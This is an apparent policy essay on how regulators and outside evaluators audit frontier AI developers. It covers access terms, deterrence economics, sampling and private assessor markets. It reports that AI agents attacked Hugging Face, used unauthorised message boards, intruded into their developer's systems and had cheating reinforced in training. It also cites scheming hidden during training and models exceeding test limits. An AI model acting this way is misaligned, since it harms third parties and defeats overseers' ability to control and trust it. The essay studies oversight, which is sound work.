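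Two resources are "fungible" if an auditor can replace some of one with more of the other and do equally well. In lie detection, 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers gave a score of 0.90, and 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave 0.92. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the missing layer. If each transcript were an $8 attempt by an agent, the additional 2,900 would cost about $23,000, which a regulator might gladly pay to avoid a long dispute over access. With swapped answers, however, an auditor who saw only the prediction could not improve the result by spending more.

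These exchange rates are weak evidence about frontier audits. The first two tasks use classifiers that take five numbers as input and learn from synthetic data, so they illustrate a principle more than they measure its size. The language models are more realistic, with up to 72 billion parameters, but the probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on that kind of lie to 0.67 on other kinds. More data often made the results on those other kinds slightly worse.

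The study also uses "compute" to mean something much less expensive than the inference compute in a dangerous-capability test. A probe with 200,000 parameters costs almost nothing to run, so the study can't show whether access could replace test attempts that use 50 million tokens each. Goyal and colleagues also didn't vary access to training data, internal records or staff, which auditors and developers argue about most.

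### An investigation by invitation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53 because the law defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly.

METR and Redwood agreed on seven questions with OpenAI on 29 July, the day the first visit began. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the agents' misconduct. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned fixes.

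The investigators also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. In its own report, published the same day, OpenAI described rising rates of complex cheating in a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and said the behaviour "was subsequently reinforced". MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* discusses that finding alongside the investigators' terms, which kept them from checking it. It also describes a proposal by Apollo Research for outsiders to inspect training runs, because a model may start scheming partway through training and hide it by the end. These outsiders would need intermediate versions of the model, training data and records of how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo is optimistic about the cost because the work would run alongside training without delaying a release, which suggests that getting permission is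 a bigger obstacle than paying for the work.

The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. But it also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

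OpenAI gave the investigators more than it had agreed to, and supplied most of the missing transcripts after they pointed out gaps. If it had refused, a larger budget would not have got them those records.

Routine evaluations involve similar terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published write-up. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company decide which of that company's non-public information the report could include.

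### What governments can demand

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model if the documents it demands don't settle whether the provider has complied, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including the source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

The Commission began using its power to demand information in August 2026. Many of its first requests were about missing training-data summaries, so they provide little evidence of how well it could examine a model that a developer wanted to protect.

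*The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) points out that CAISI, the American institute, relies on "voluntary agreements" with developers. It doesn't need an agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and it has published evaluations of several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Budget and staff are the main limits on its testing of downloadable models, but to test American companies' closed models it also needs the developer's consent.

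CAISI may also have lost the freedom to publish its findings on frontier models. On 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop, and asked the White House to let it continue where possible. An executive order of 2 June had required the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

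Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that in August the administration briefed a handful of companies on a new framework for voluntary reviews and told them it would not publish the framework. Other companies may be reluctant to volunteer for a review whose terms they haven't seen. Raising CAISI's budget to $84 million would let it test more of what developers offer, but it would still need their permission. It also could not warn the public if the reported order still applied.

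American courts can force a company to hand over documents once someone sues it. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may uncover records that the August investigators never saw, but only months after the harm.

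### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the two companies moved towards different arrangements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

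On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

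METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, is in the lowest tier.

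OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro, the company is offering source code, training data and discussions with staff "based on what each evaluation needs". METR's two assessments will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. These may fill part of the gap left in August. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

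| Checker | What it may examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | Withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture; can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, and records of flagged behaviour and interventions | Chooses which staff Apollo may talk to; can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
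| CAISI | Closed models that developers agree to share | Decides whether to take part |
| European Commission | Documents, models and source code | Can contest a demand, but risks a fine for refusing |

Staff interviews are a particular weakness at OpenAI. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a violation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

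The blogger thezvi welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge. Anthropic's arrangement comes much closer to what was promised. According to UA.News, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. But bank inspectors work for a government with legal powers over the bank, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. The voluntary White House accord does not specify how companies should conduct independent reviews, so each developer can set its own terms.

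### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about trade secrets. According to Reuters, they fear that evaluators who work inside one company could take what they learn to a rival. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would worsen the shortage of evaluators, because an organisation like METR would need separate teams for Anthropic and OpenAI.

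Companies' concern about protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but auditors need some of the same information to judge whether a model is dangerous. Details of how a company trained its model could help a competitor copy it and could also explain why the model deceives people. If the company alone decides which details to withhold, an auditor can't tell whether it is protecting a secret or hiding a violation.

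Security is another reason. Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors. Outside testing can also go wrong. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that two testing partners had found models going beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. The theft of METR's key for public models shows that evaluators can have weak security too. These are good reasons to have testers work on a developer's secure premises, but the developer doesn't need control over the findings.

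Developers may also want time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. OpenAI included this among the principles it proposed in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay would keep attackers from exploiting an unfixed flaw, though a regulator would need to see the finding immediately. Privacy is easier to protect because an auditor often doesn't need customers' names or the contents of their conversations.

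### A test that kept both sides' secrets

Some audits can avoid the conflict over secrecy. In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without revealing its questions to Google or seeing the model's weights. MINT Research describes how it worked:

1. AVERI and Google agreed on the code that would run the test.
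2. AVERI supplied encrypted questions from an unused part of a safety test, and Google supplied the encrypted model.
3. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory outsiders can't read. The hardware produced a signed record, called an attestation, to confirm which code was running.
4. The model answered the questions inside the enclave.
5. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers. It graded them and sent Google a confidential report.

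The method protects both a regulator's private questions and a developer's weights. It might also help with the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task. If an auditor can verify which code produced an answer, the developer has less opportunity to substitute another, even when the auditor can't see the hidden layers.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI could not inspect all of it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, so AVERI still had to trust the company it was testing. The model was also small enough to run on one chip, whereas the largest models need many. AVERI and Google published the method but no safety score, so the public learned nothing new about the model's safety.

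The extra computing cost was under 5%, according to the project's technical report, which based the figure on measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. That would add at most $800 to a $16,000 set of attempts. The main expense was staff time for legal agreements and code review.

An enclave can't replace interviews or a search through internal records, and the test needed Google's consent. A law could require developers to accept such tests on standard terms, so lawyers would not have to negotiate each one from scratch. Legal powers would then reduce the cost of checking as well as improve access. Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 require security and privacy but give little detail on how to achieve them.

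## The case that a few audits and large penalties are enough

A regulator with full legal powers would still have to decide how often to audit. Audits are expensive and fines cost little to collect, so the regulator could save money by auditing rarely and imposing large fines. If that works, the price of an audit hardly matters, because the regulator needs few audits.

The economist Gary Becker made this argument in his 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people break a rule when they expect to gain more that way than by using their time and money differently. If they are indifferent to risk, only the average penalty matters to them, so a 50% chance of losing $20 million deters them as much as a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. But the 50% chance requires about fifty times as much checking. Catching offenders takes police and court time, while a fine only transfers money.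 For offenders who are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to push the chance of punishment close to zero and raise the fine to match.

Becker's case for rare, huge fines depends on how offenders view risk. Such a fine deters cautious people more than its average amount suggests, but deters people who like risk less. Becker cited two studies of serious crime in American states which found that the chance of conviction usually affected the crime rate more than the severity of the sentence did. He took this as a sign that criminals like risk. If they do, a government should keep checking at some moderate rate. Companies that spend billions of dollars on unproven products may also like risk.

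Becker's goal also differs from that of most AI rules. He wanted to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of enforcement, and he counted the offender's gain as a benefit, so the average penalty should roughly match the harm. If a violation does $30 million of harm on average and the regulator catches one violator in ten, the fine should be about $300 million. A developer that saves $10 million by violating would then comply, while one that saves $50 million would violate and risk the fine, and Becker would accept that. A regulator that wants full compliance has to base the penalty on what developers gain.

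### The condition when tests make mistakes

As in the inspection game, a developer that breaks the rule saves g and loses psF on average. If audits sometimes accuse innocent developers, at the false alarm rate f, one that keeps the rule also loses pfF on average. Complying is at least as good as violating when

−pfF ≥ g − psF

which rearranges to

p(s − f)F ≥ g

False alarms weaken deterrence because developers who comply may be penalised anyway. If audits flag innocent developers as often as guilty ones, the difference between the two rates, s − f, is zero, and even an enormous penalty gives developers no reason to comply.

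In the inspection game, the developer saves $10 million by violating the rules, the penalty is $100 million, and a $2 million audit finds half of all violations. The table shows how often the regulator has to audit, given these numbers, to deter every violation.

| Assumptions | Audit probability needed | Average cost per release |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 20% | $400,000 |
| False alarm rate of 10% | 25% | $500,000 |
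| The same, with compliance cost halved to $5 million | 12.5% | $250,000 |
| The same, with checking cost halved to $1 million | 25% | $250,000 |
| False alarm rate of 10%, penalty of $500 million | 5% | $100,000 |
| False alarm rate of 40%, penalty of $100 million | 100% | $2 million |

With ten releases a year and no false alarms, a regulator that can commit to an audit schedule spends $4 million, and no developer breaks the rule. In the game where it could not commit, it spent the same amount and two developers a year still broke the rule. Once the regulator can commit, cheaper compliance saves it as much as cheaper checking does, so it is no longer true that only cheaper checking helps enforcement.

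The last row matters for vaguely worded rules. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated in June, would have auditors assess whether a company's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. If auditors applying that test failed half of the bad companies and 40% of the good ones, the regulator would have to audit every company every time, even with a $100 million penalty.

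### How a legal duty makes the threat believable

A legislature can hold a regulator to its promised rate of audits by making the audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits of frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must hire an independent auditor and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no such requirement.

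Illinois officials don't decide each year whether an audit is worth the money, and the state doesn't pay for it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so a missing audit is easy to notice. Developers also share the cost of administering the law, which protects that work from a tight state budget.

Two later steps are less certain. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the law does not require a suit, however bad the report. A developer could also skip the audit, for which the first penalty is at most $1 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with first-hand evidence costs $1 million or more, so a company that expected an embarrassing report might find it cheaper to pay the fine. However, a second missed audit could cost it up to $3 million, and its refusal would be public.

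In the European Union, by contrast, no developer is certain to be audited, but refusing an audit can bring the full fine, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Since an audit might miss the violation and a refusal is obvious, a guilty developer usually does better to allow the audit.

### What the actual fines would deter

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American states cap penalties at fixed sums. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act sets maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's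 *Section 1427* (2026), and Illinois has the same limits.

The table applies these maximums to an audit that detects 50% of violations and has a 10% false alarm rate. It converts euros to dollars at $1.15 per euro.

| Law | Maximum fine | Largest saving that a certain audit deters | Audit probability needed to deter a $10 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | $240 million | 4% |
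| EU AI Act, turnover of $500 million | €15 million ($17 million) | $7 million | No rate deters |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $400,000 | No rate deters |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | $400,000 | No rate deters |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | $1.2 million | No rate deters |

In theory, Becker's argument works well for large developers in Europe. If ten of them together released 40 models a year, and the Commission always imposed the maximum fine, it would need fewer than two audits a year to deter them from breaking the rules to save $10 million. It could afford that even if each audit cost several times the $2 million in the example. But if it usually imposed a tenth of the maximum, it would have to audit 42% of releases.

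In the three American states, fines cannot deter a developer that would save $10 million by breaking the rule. Even if every release were audited perfectly and at no cost, a first offender would still be $9 million better off. Contrary to the cost argument, then, cheaper audits would not help, but cheaper compliance could, because a developer that saved less than $400,000 by breaking the rule would have reason to obey it.

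The states chose these low figures deliberately. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Under New York's old $30 million maximum, auditing 83% of releases would have deterred a repeat offender from a $10 million violation.

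A prosecutor might get a larger total penalty by counting several violations. A developer that ignored its safety framework, published a false statement about it and failed to report an incident would have committed three. But even if an audit is certain, deterring a developer from breaking the rules to save $10 million takes a total penalty of $25 million, which means 25 violations in California or nine in Illinois.

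The assumed saving of $10 million may be much too low. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day. If a new model would raise sales by 10% and a safety test delayed it by 30 days, skipping the test would be worth about $164 million. The Commission would then need to audit 68% of releases to deter the violation. With a 60-day delay, no audit rate would be enough. A fine of 3% of turnover equals eleven days' sales, so it can't outweigh an advantage worth months of sales.

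On the other hand, a developer that breaks a rule may lose more than the fine. Customers may leave, and in Illinois they will be able to read the auditor's summary. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. If a model brings in half of the same developer's revenue, three weeks off the market would cost about as much as the largest possible fine. The American state laws in the table rely on civil penalties, so most of the pressure on a developer there would have to come from customers, investors and lawsuits under other laws.

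### Sampling with only a handful of developers

A tax authority can audit a random 1% of millions of taxpayers. With ten frontier developers, a 20% audit rate means auditing two of them a year, and a developer could go a decade without an audit. The regulator can avoid this by visiting every developer each year and sampling within each company.

| What the auditor samples | Example of a violation | Chance that the sample includes it |
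|---|---|---|
| 5 of a developer's 20 models | One model lacks a required filter | 25% |
| 20 of the 200 claims in its safety reports | Ten claims are false | 66% |
| 12 days of the year | The filter was off for 30 days | 65% |
| 10,000 logged requests | The filter failed on one request in 10,000 | 63% |

Sampling logs is the easiest method to extend, since an AI model can do the first reading. Increasing the sample from 10,000 requests to 30,000 raises the chance of including at least one violation to 95%. The auditor could still miss it, so the chance of detection is lower.

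Sampling can find widespread carelessness but often misses a single important lie. If only one of the 200 claims is false, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including it. Suppose the developer falsely claims that the hacking filter works, and that this saves it $10 million. With a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the penalty would have to be $250 million to deter the lie. An auditor should therefore check the few decisive claims every time and sample the rest at random.

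The developer must not be able to prepare for the draw. If an auditor announces on Monday which logs it will inspect on Friday, the developer has four days to alter them. A law could require developers to file a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with the regulator, so that the auditor could detect any later change. The list of models is harder to protect, because an auditor cannot draw a model that the developer has left off it.

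### Evidence from taxes and pollution

Tax authorities have run the best experiments on whether audits deter rule-breaking. In one, published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and four colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority to study more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and none of the rest. The next year, it sent some of the employees in the study letters warning of a 50% or 100% chance of an audit, while others got no letter.

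Almost nobody had cheated on income that an employer or bank also reported to the government, but people had hidden around 40% of the income that only they reported. Past audits and warning letters both made people declare more of this self-reported income, and the 100% letter worked better than the 50% one. They had almost no effect on income that an employer or bank also reported, where there was little cheating to deter.

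Most of what AI developers tell regulators resembles the second kind of income, because nobody outside the company holds a matching record. If cloud providers reported how much computing power each developer had used, a regulator could compare those figures with the developer's own without an audit. This would help with hidden training runs, but a cloud provider cannot tell whether a safety test was honest.

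Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw studied more than 53,000 random tax audits in Britain. About a third of the people audited had understated their tax. Those caught reported more tax for at least five years afterwards, and this additional tax was worth about one and a half times what the audits themselves recovered. People whose returns had been correct did not change their behaviour. If AI developers react similarly, one audit could improve a company's conduct for years, but the effect might not last as long because frontier models change so quickly.

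Joel Slemrod and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in 2001. In a trial in Minnesota, the state told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Compared with a group that got no letter, people on low and middle incomes reported more income, but people on high incomes reported less. The researchers suggested that wealthy taxpayers with professional advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer. Frontier developers have large legal departments, so they are more like these taxpayers than like ordinary wage earners.

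In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested more frequent factory inspections with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Unlike the same team's experiment on how auditors are paid, this one concerned the government's own inspectors. In a sample of 960 plants, the regulator roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group, and it had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing which plants to visit.

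The plants that received the extra inspections complied only slightly more. One reason was that random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When it used its own judgment, the regulator inspected half of the plants less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used the results to model the regulator's choices, and estimated that its chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though it had poor information about which plants polluted.

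Penalties were the other weakness. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, but it mostly kept these measures for the worst cases. For a plant moderately over the limit, an extra inspection therefore increased the chance of being caught much more than the chance of being punished, whereas Becker's condition requires both detection and punishment.

The Gujarat result is a reason not to spread AI audits evenly. A regulator should focus on the most capable new models and on companies with a record of incidents, and use random checks to find problems it did not expect. The three-to-one estimate might not apply to AI, because it depends on how well inspectors in Gujarat could guess which plants were dirty. A regulator that has never audited a frontier developer would have much less information for making such guesses.

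These studies all changed the number of checks or warnings and left the penalties unchanged, so none of them tested Becker's boldest idea, a very rare check with a ruinous penalty. They support the view that audits change behaviour, especially when people expect them, but they don't show that a regulator can safely replace most of its audits with bigger fines.

### Harm that a fine cannot repair

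Under deterrence, some developers will still break the rule and be penalized later. That may be tolerable for a late report, but less so for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a regulator catches one violator in ten, Becker's formula sets the fine for $1 billion of harm at $10 billion, but a fine that large would not protect the victims any better.

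The usual reply is that a law can punish a violation before any harm occurs. The American states do this when they penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework. Penalties also deter violations in advance if the developer expects to be caught. But amendments in California limited certain categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

However, deterrence has to work on every developer, because a single company that misjudges the odds of an audit or doesn't care about the fine could cause a disaster. For the gravest dangers, a regulator would want to check each model before allowing its release. Every such model would then be audited, so the price of each audit would matter again.

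### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so a fine of $100 million deters a start-up with $30 million no more than a fine of $30 million would. To deter the start-up, the regulator would have to audit 83% of its releases instead of 25%, assuming the same rates of detection and false alarm as before. A company with less than $25 million would break the rule even if every release were audited.

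This is a small problem for today's leading developers, because they are among the richest companies in the world and a fine tied to turnover stays within what they can pay. It could grow as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls and smaller companies catch up. A law could require those companies to carry insurance or deposit money in advance. It could also make executives personally liable, although Becker pointed out that prison, unlike a fine, costs the rest of society money.

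A fine does little to deter a company that is close to failing. If releasing a model early might save the company, its managers may reason that a fine would only finish off a business that was going to collapse anyway.

### Courts that hold back

Judges and juries may refuse to convict if they consider the punishment excessive. Becker saw this as a possible limit on his argument. He noted that English law once prescribed death for minor crimes but the courts seldom carried it out.

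Suppose courts uphold 80% of findings when the penalty is $100 million. With a 10% false alarm rate, the regulator must then audit 31% of releases, rather than the 25% it would need if courts upheld every finding. If it asks for $200 million and courts uphold only 40% of findings, it gains nothing, because the average penalty per finding is still $80 million. Legislators can also hold back from large penalties, as they did in California and New York.

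Fines that rise with the seriousness of the violation and the size of the company should make judges less reluctant to impose them. All three state laws let the amount depend on severity. Cheaper audits would also help. Becker concluded that better police technology reduces the need for severe punishments, and thought this might explain why punishments had become milder as policing improved. If an AI regulator could afford to audit every release with the same accuracy, a $25 million penalty would deter as well as a $100 million penalty does at a 25% audit rate, and courts would probably be more willing to impose the smaller penalty.

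### Punishing the innocent

If the threat of penalties works perfectly, every developer complies, so every violation an auditor reports is a false alarm. With 40 releases a year, a 25% audit rate and a 10% false alarm rate, about one innocent developer a year would face a $100 million penalty. Developers would contest each case, and courts would come to distrust the audits.

Making audits rarer and fines larger doesn't change the average burden on the innocent. When the penalty is just large enough to deter, the condition gives

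pfF = gf/(s − f)

In the example this is $2.5 million per release, whatever the combination of p and F. But the burden falls more unevenly when audits are fewer and penalties larger. With a $1 billion penalty, an innocent developer would be punished about once in ten years, and the fine could destroy it. Becker considered such unequal treatment a possible harm to society, although he was writing about guilty people, only a few of whom are caught.

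A regulator can reduce wrongful penalties by confirming each alarm with a second test. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first, the combined detection rate falls to 25% and the false alarm rate to 1%. The regulator then needs to audit 42% of releases. The average cost per release rises from $500,000 to about $920,000, but wrongful penalties drop from one a year to one every six years.

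Legislators have protected honest developers in other ways. The Illinois General Assembly exempted companies' good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. The Commission must find that a provider acted intentionally or negligently before fining it. These rules lower the false alarm rate but also the detection rate, since a dishonest developer can claim to have made an honest mistake.

### Companies that learn what auditors check

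Becker's condition assumes that audits happen with probability p and that the developer can't predict what they will cover. If auditors look at the public chatbot every year and never at internal research models, the audit probability is 100% for the chatbot and zero for the research models, so the developer can break the rule in the research models without an audit finding it. Annual audits by the same firm are particularly easy to predict, because the developer sees each year which documents the auditor asks for.

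Regulators routinely tested new diesel cars in the laboratory, so Volkswagen could be certain that its cars would be checked. It installed software that recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The fraud came to light after university researchers in West Virginia measured the cars' emissions on the road, and it eventually cost the company more than $30 billion. The risk of such a loss had not deterred Volkswagen, presumably because its managers thought they had almost no chance of being caught.

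An AI regulator can make its audits harder to predict by changing its tests, choosing dates and logs at random, and keeping part of its budget for unannounced checks. Surprising developers with tests of the model itself is harder, because the developer runs the computers, can see the questions arriving, and may be able to tell an evaluator's account from a customer's. Auditors could disguise their requests as ordinary traffic, much as the West Virginia researchers took their equipment out on the road, but they would have to give up the special access that lets them switch off a filter or read a model's reasoning.

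## The case that developers should pay for independent audits

Public budgets funded most of the audits in the earlier examples. A law can make developers pay instead, as Illinois will do for the largest ones from 2028, so that the regulator's budget no longer limits the number of audits. Some supporters of this approach want governments to license private assessors, who would compete for developers' business.

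In the worked example of the inspection game, the regulator pays $2 million for an audit that finds half of all violations, and 20% of releases break the rule. If developers paid for the audits instead, and the regulator spent only $200,000 checking each auditor's work, the violation rate would fall to 2%, as long as auditors still found half of all violations and reported them. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its income may not look as hard. If the detection rate drops below 10%, no number of audits will deter violations.

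### Private regulators with public goals

Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed such a market in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It would work roughly as follows:

1. The government sets a goal, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits.
3. Each developer has to buy the services of one of them.
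4. The private regulator designs its own tests and procedures and applies them to its clients.
5. The government checks whether the private regulators are meeting the goal.

Clark and Hadfield want private regulators to compete on cost and convenience, not on how much safety they deliver, which the government decides. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would also let governments authorise these regulators to collect fines. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would have the narrower job of judging whether a company's precautions are adequate.

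Competition could make audits cheaper. An assessor that learned to do the same audit at half the cost could keep the savings as profit until rivals caught up, an incentive that a government institute lacks. Private assessors can also pay market salaries.

An assessor can also cut its costs by doing a worse job, so the government has to be able to detect poor work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge private regulators by the number of incidents that damage property or injure people. This measure would work for common accidents but not for catastrophes. If the goal is no more than one catastrophe in 500 years, and a lax assessor's clients would cause one every 50 years on average, there is only about a 10% chance that a catastrophe will expose the assessor within five years.

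The government would therefore have to check the assessors' work directly. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, and suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. Repeating one in ten would add about 10% to the total cost.

*Both eyes open* (2023) models a regulatory market and warns against the government paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would learn to behave just well enough for the level of scrutiny they expected, and private regulators would have little reason to invest in better tests. The paper recommends paying private regulators unless they miss something they should have caught, which again depends on somebody else discovering what they missed.

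### The assessors and their money

Official figures on AI assurance, the business of testing, auditing and certifying AI systems, are scarce. In 2024, the British government estimated that 524 companies, 84 of them specialists, sold such services in Britain, employing about 12,600 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy. These figures cover all kinds of AI and don't show how much of the work concerns frontier models, but it is probably very little. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on frontier safety evaluation at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Three hundred people would equal about 2% of the British industry's workforce.

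The best-known frontier assessor, METR, doesn't sell its assessments. It is funded mainly by donations, including some from Britain's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free tokens from them, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The increase may be smaller than it looks, because donors can spread a commitment over several years.

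AVERI, Brundage's nonprofit, also refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models. Its donors include some AI company employees, according to The Decoder. By January it had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target, which was meant to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The full $13 million works out at about $464,000 per person per year.

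Apollo Research is smaller than METR. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at 15 to 20 in January, so the six people it is placing at OpenAI would be at least 30% of that workforce.

Vals AI, a for-profit company, measures how well models do professional work such as law and finance. According to CNBC, it has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year and raised $40 million in August. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* adds that its revenue is eight times what it was in all of 2025. Businesses will evidently pay to learn which model works best, but they may not pay to learn whether a developer is breaking a safety rule. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the investment, also owns shares in OpenAI.

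Large consultancies have the staff and office space to expand quickly. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly to place employees from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, at Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Anthropic's models. An unfavourable report could therefore cost Accenture more than the assessment fee.

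*Both eyes open* also raises the risk that a successful assessor might sell itself to a developer. In February 2025, the US government's AI institute chose Scale AI, a for-profit data company, as its first outside evaluator. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argued that building government testing facilities would be expensive and slow. Four months later, Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired Scale's chief executive to run Meta's AI research. Licensing rules could forbid such deals, but investors might then put less money into assessors.

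### Whether an audit firm could live on fees

Assessors rarely publish prices for frontier audits. The estimates by Brundage and colleagues, from $300,000 for a limited audit to $1 million or more for a moderate one, are the nearest thing to a price list. We can check whether such prices would keep a firm in business, using these assumptions:

- The firm has 30 employees, each costing $464,000 a year, as at AVERI.
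- It spends another $1 million a year on liability insurance and new tests, which brings its fixed costs to about $15 million.
- Twenty of the employees are assessors, who spend three-quarters of their time on audits.
- A short audit takes one person-year of work, such as four people for three months. A deep audit takes three, such as six people for six months.
- Each audit uses $88,000 of compute for ordinary testing or $2.4 million for intensive testing, as in the earlier examples.

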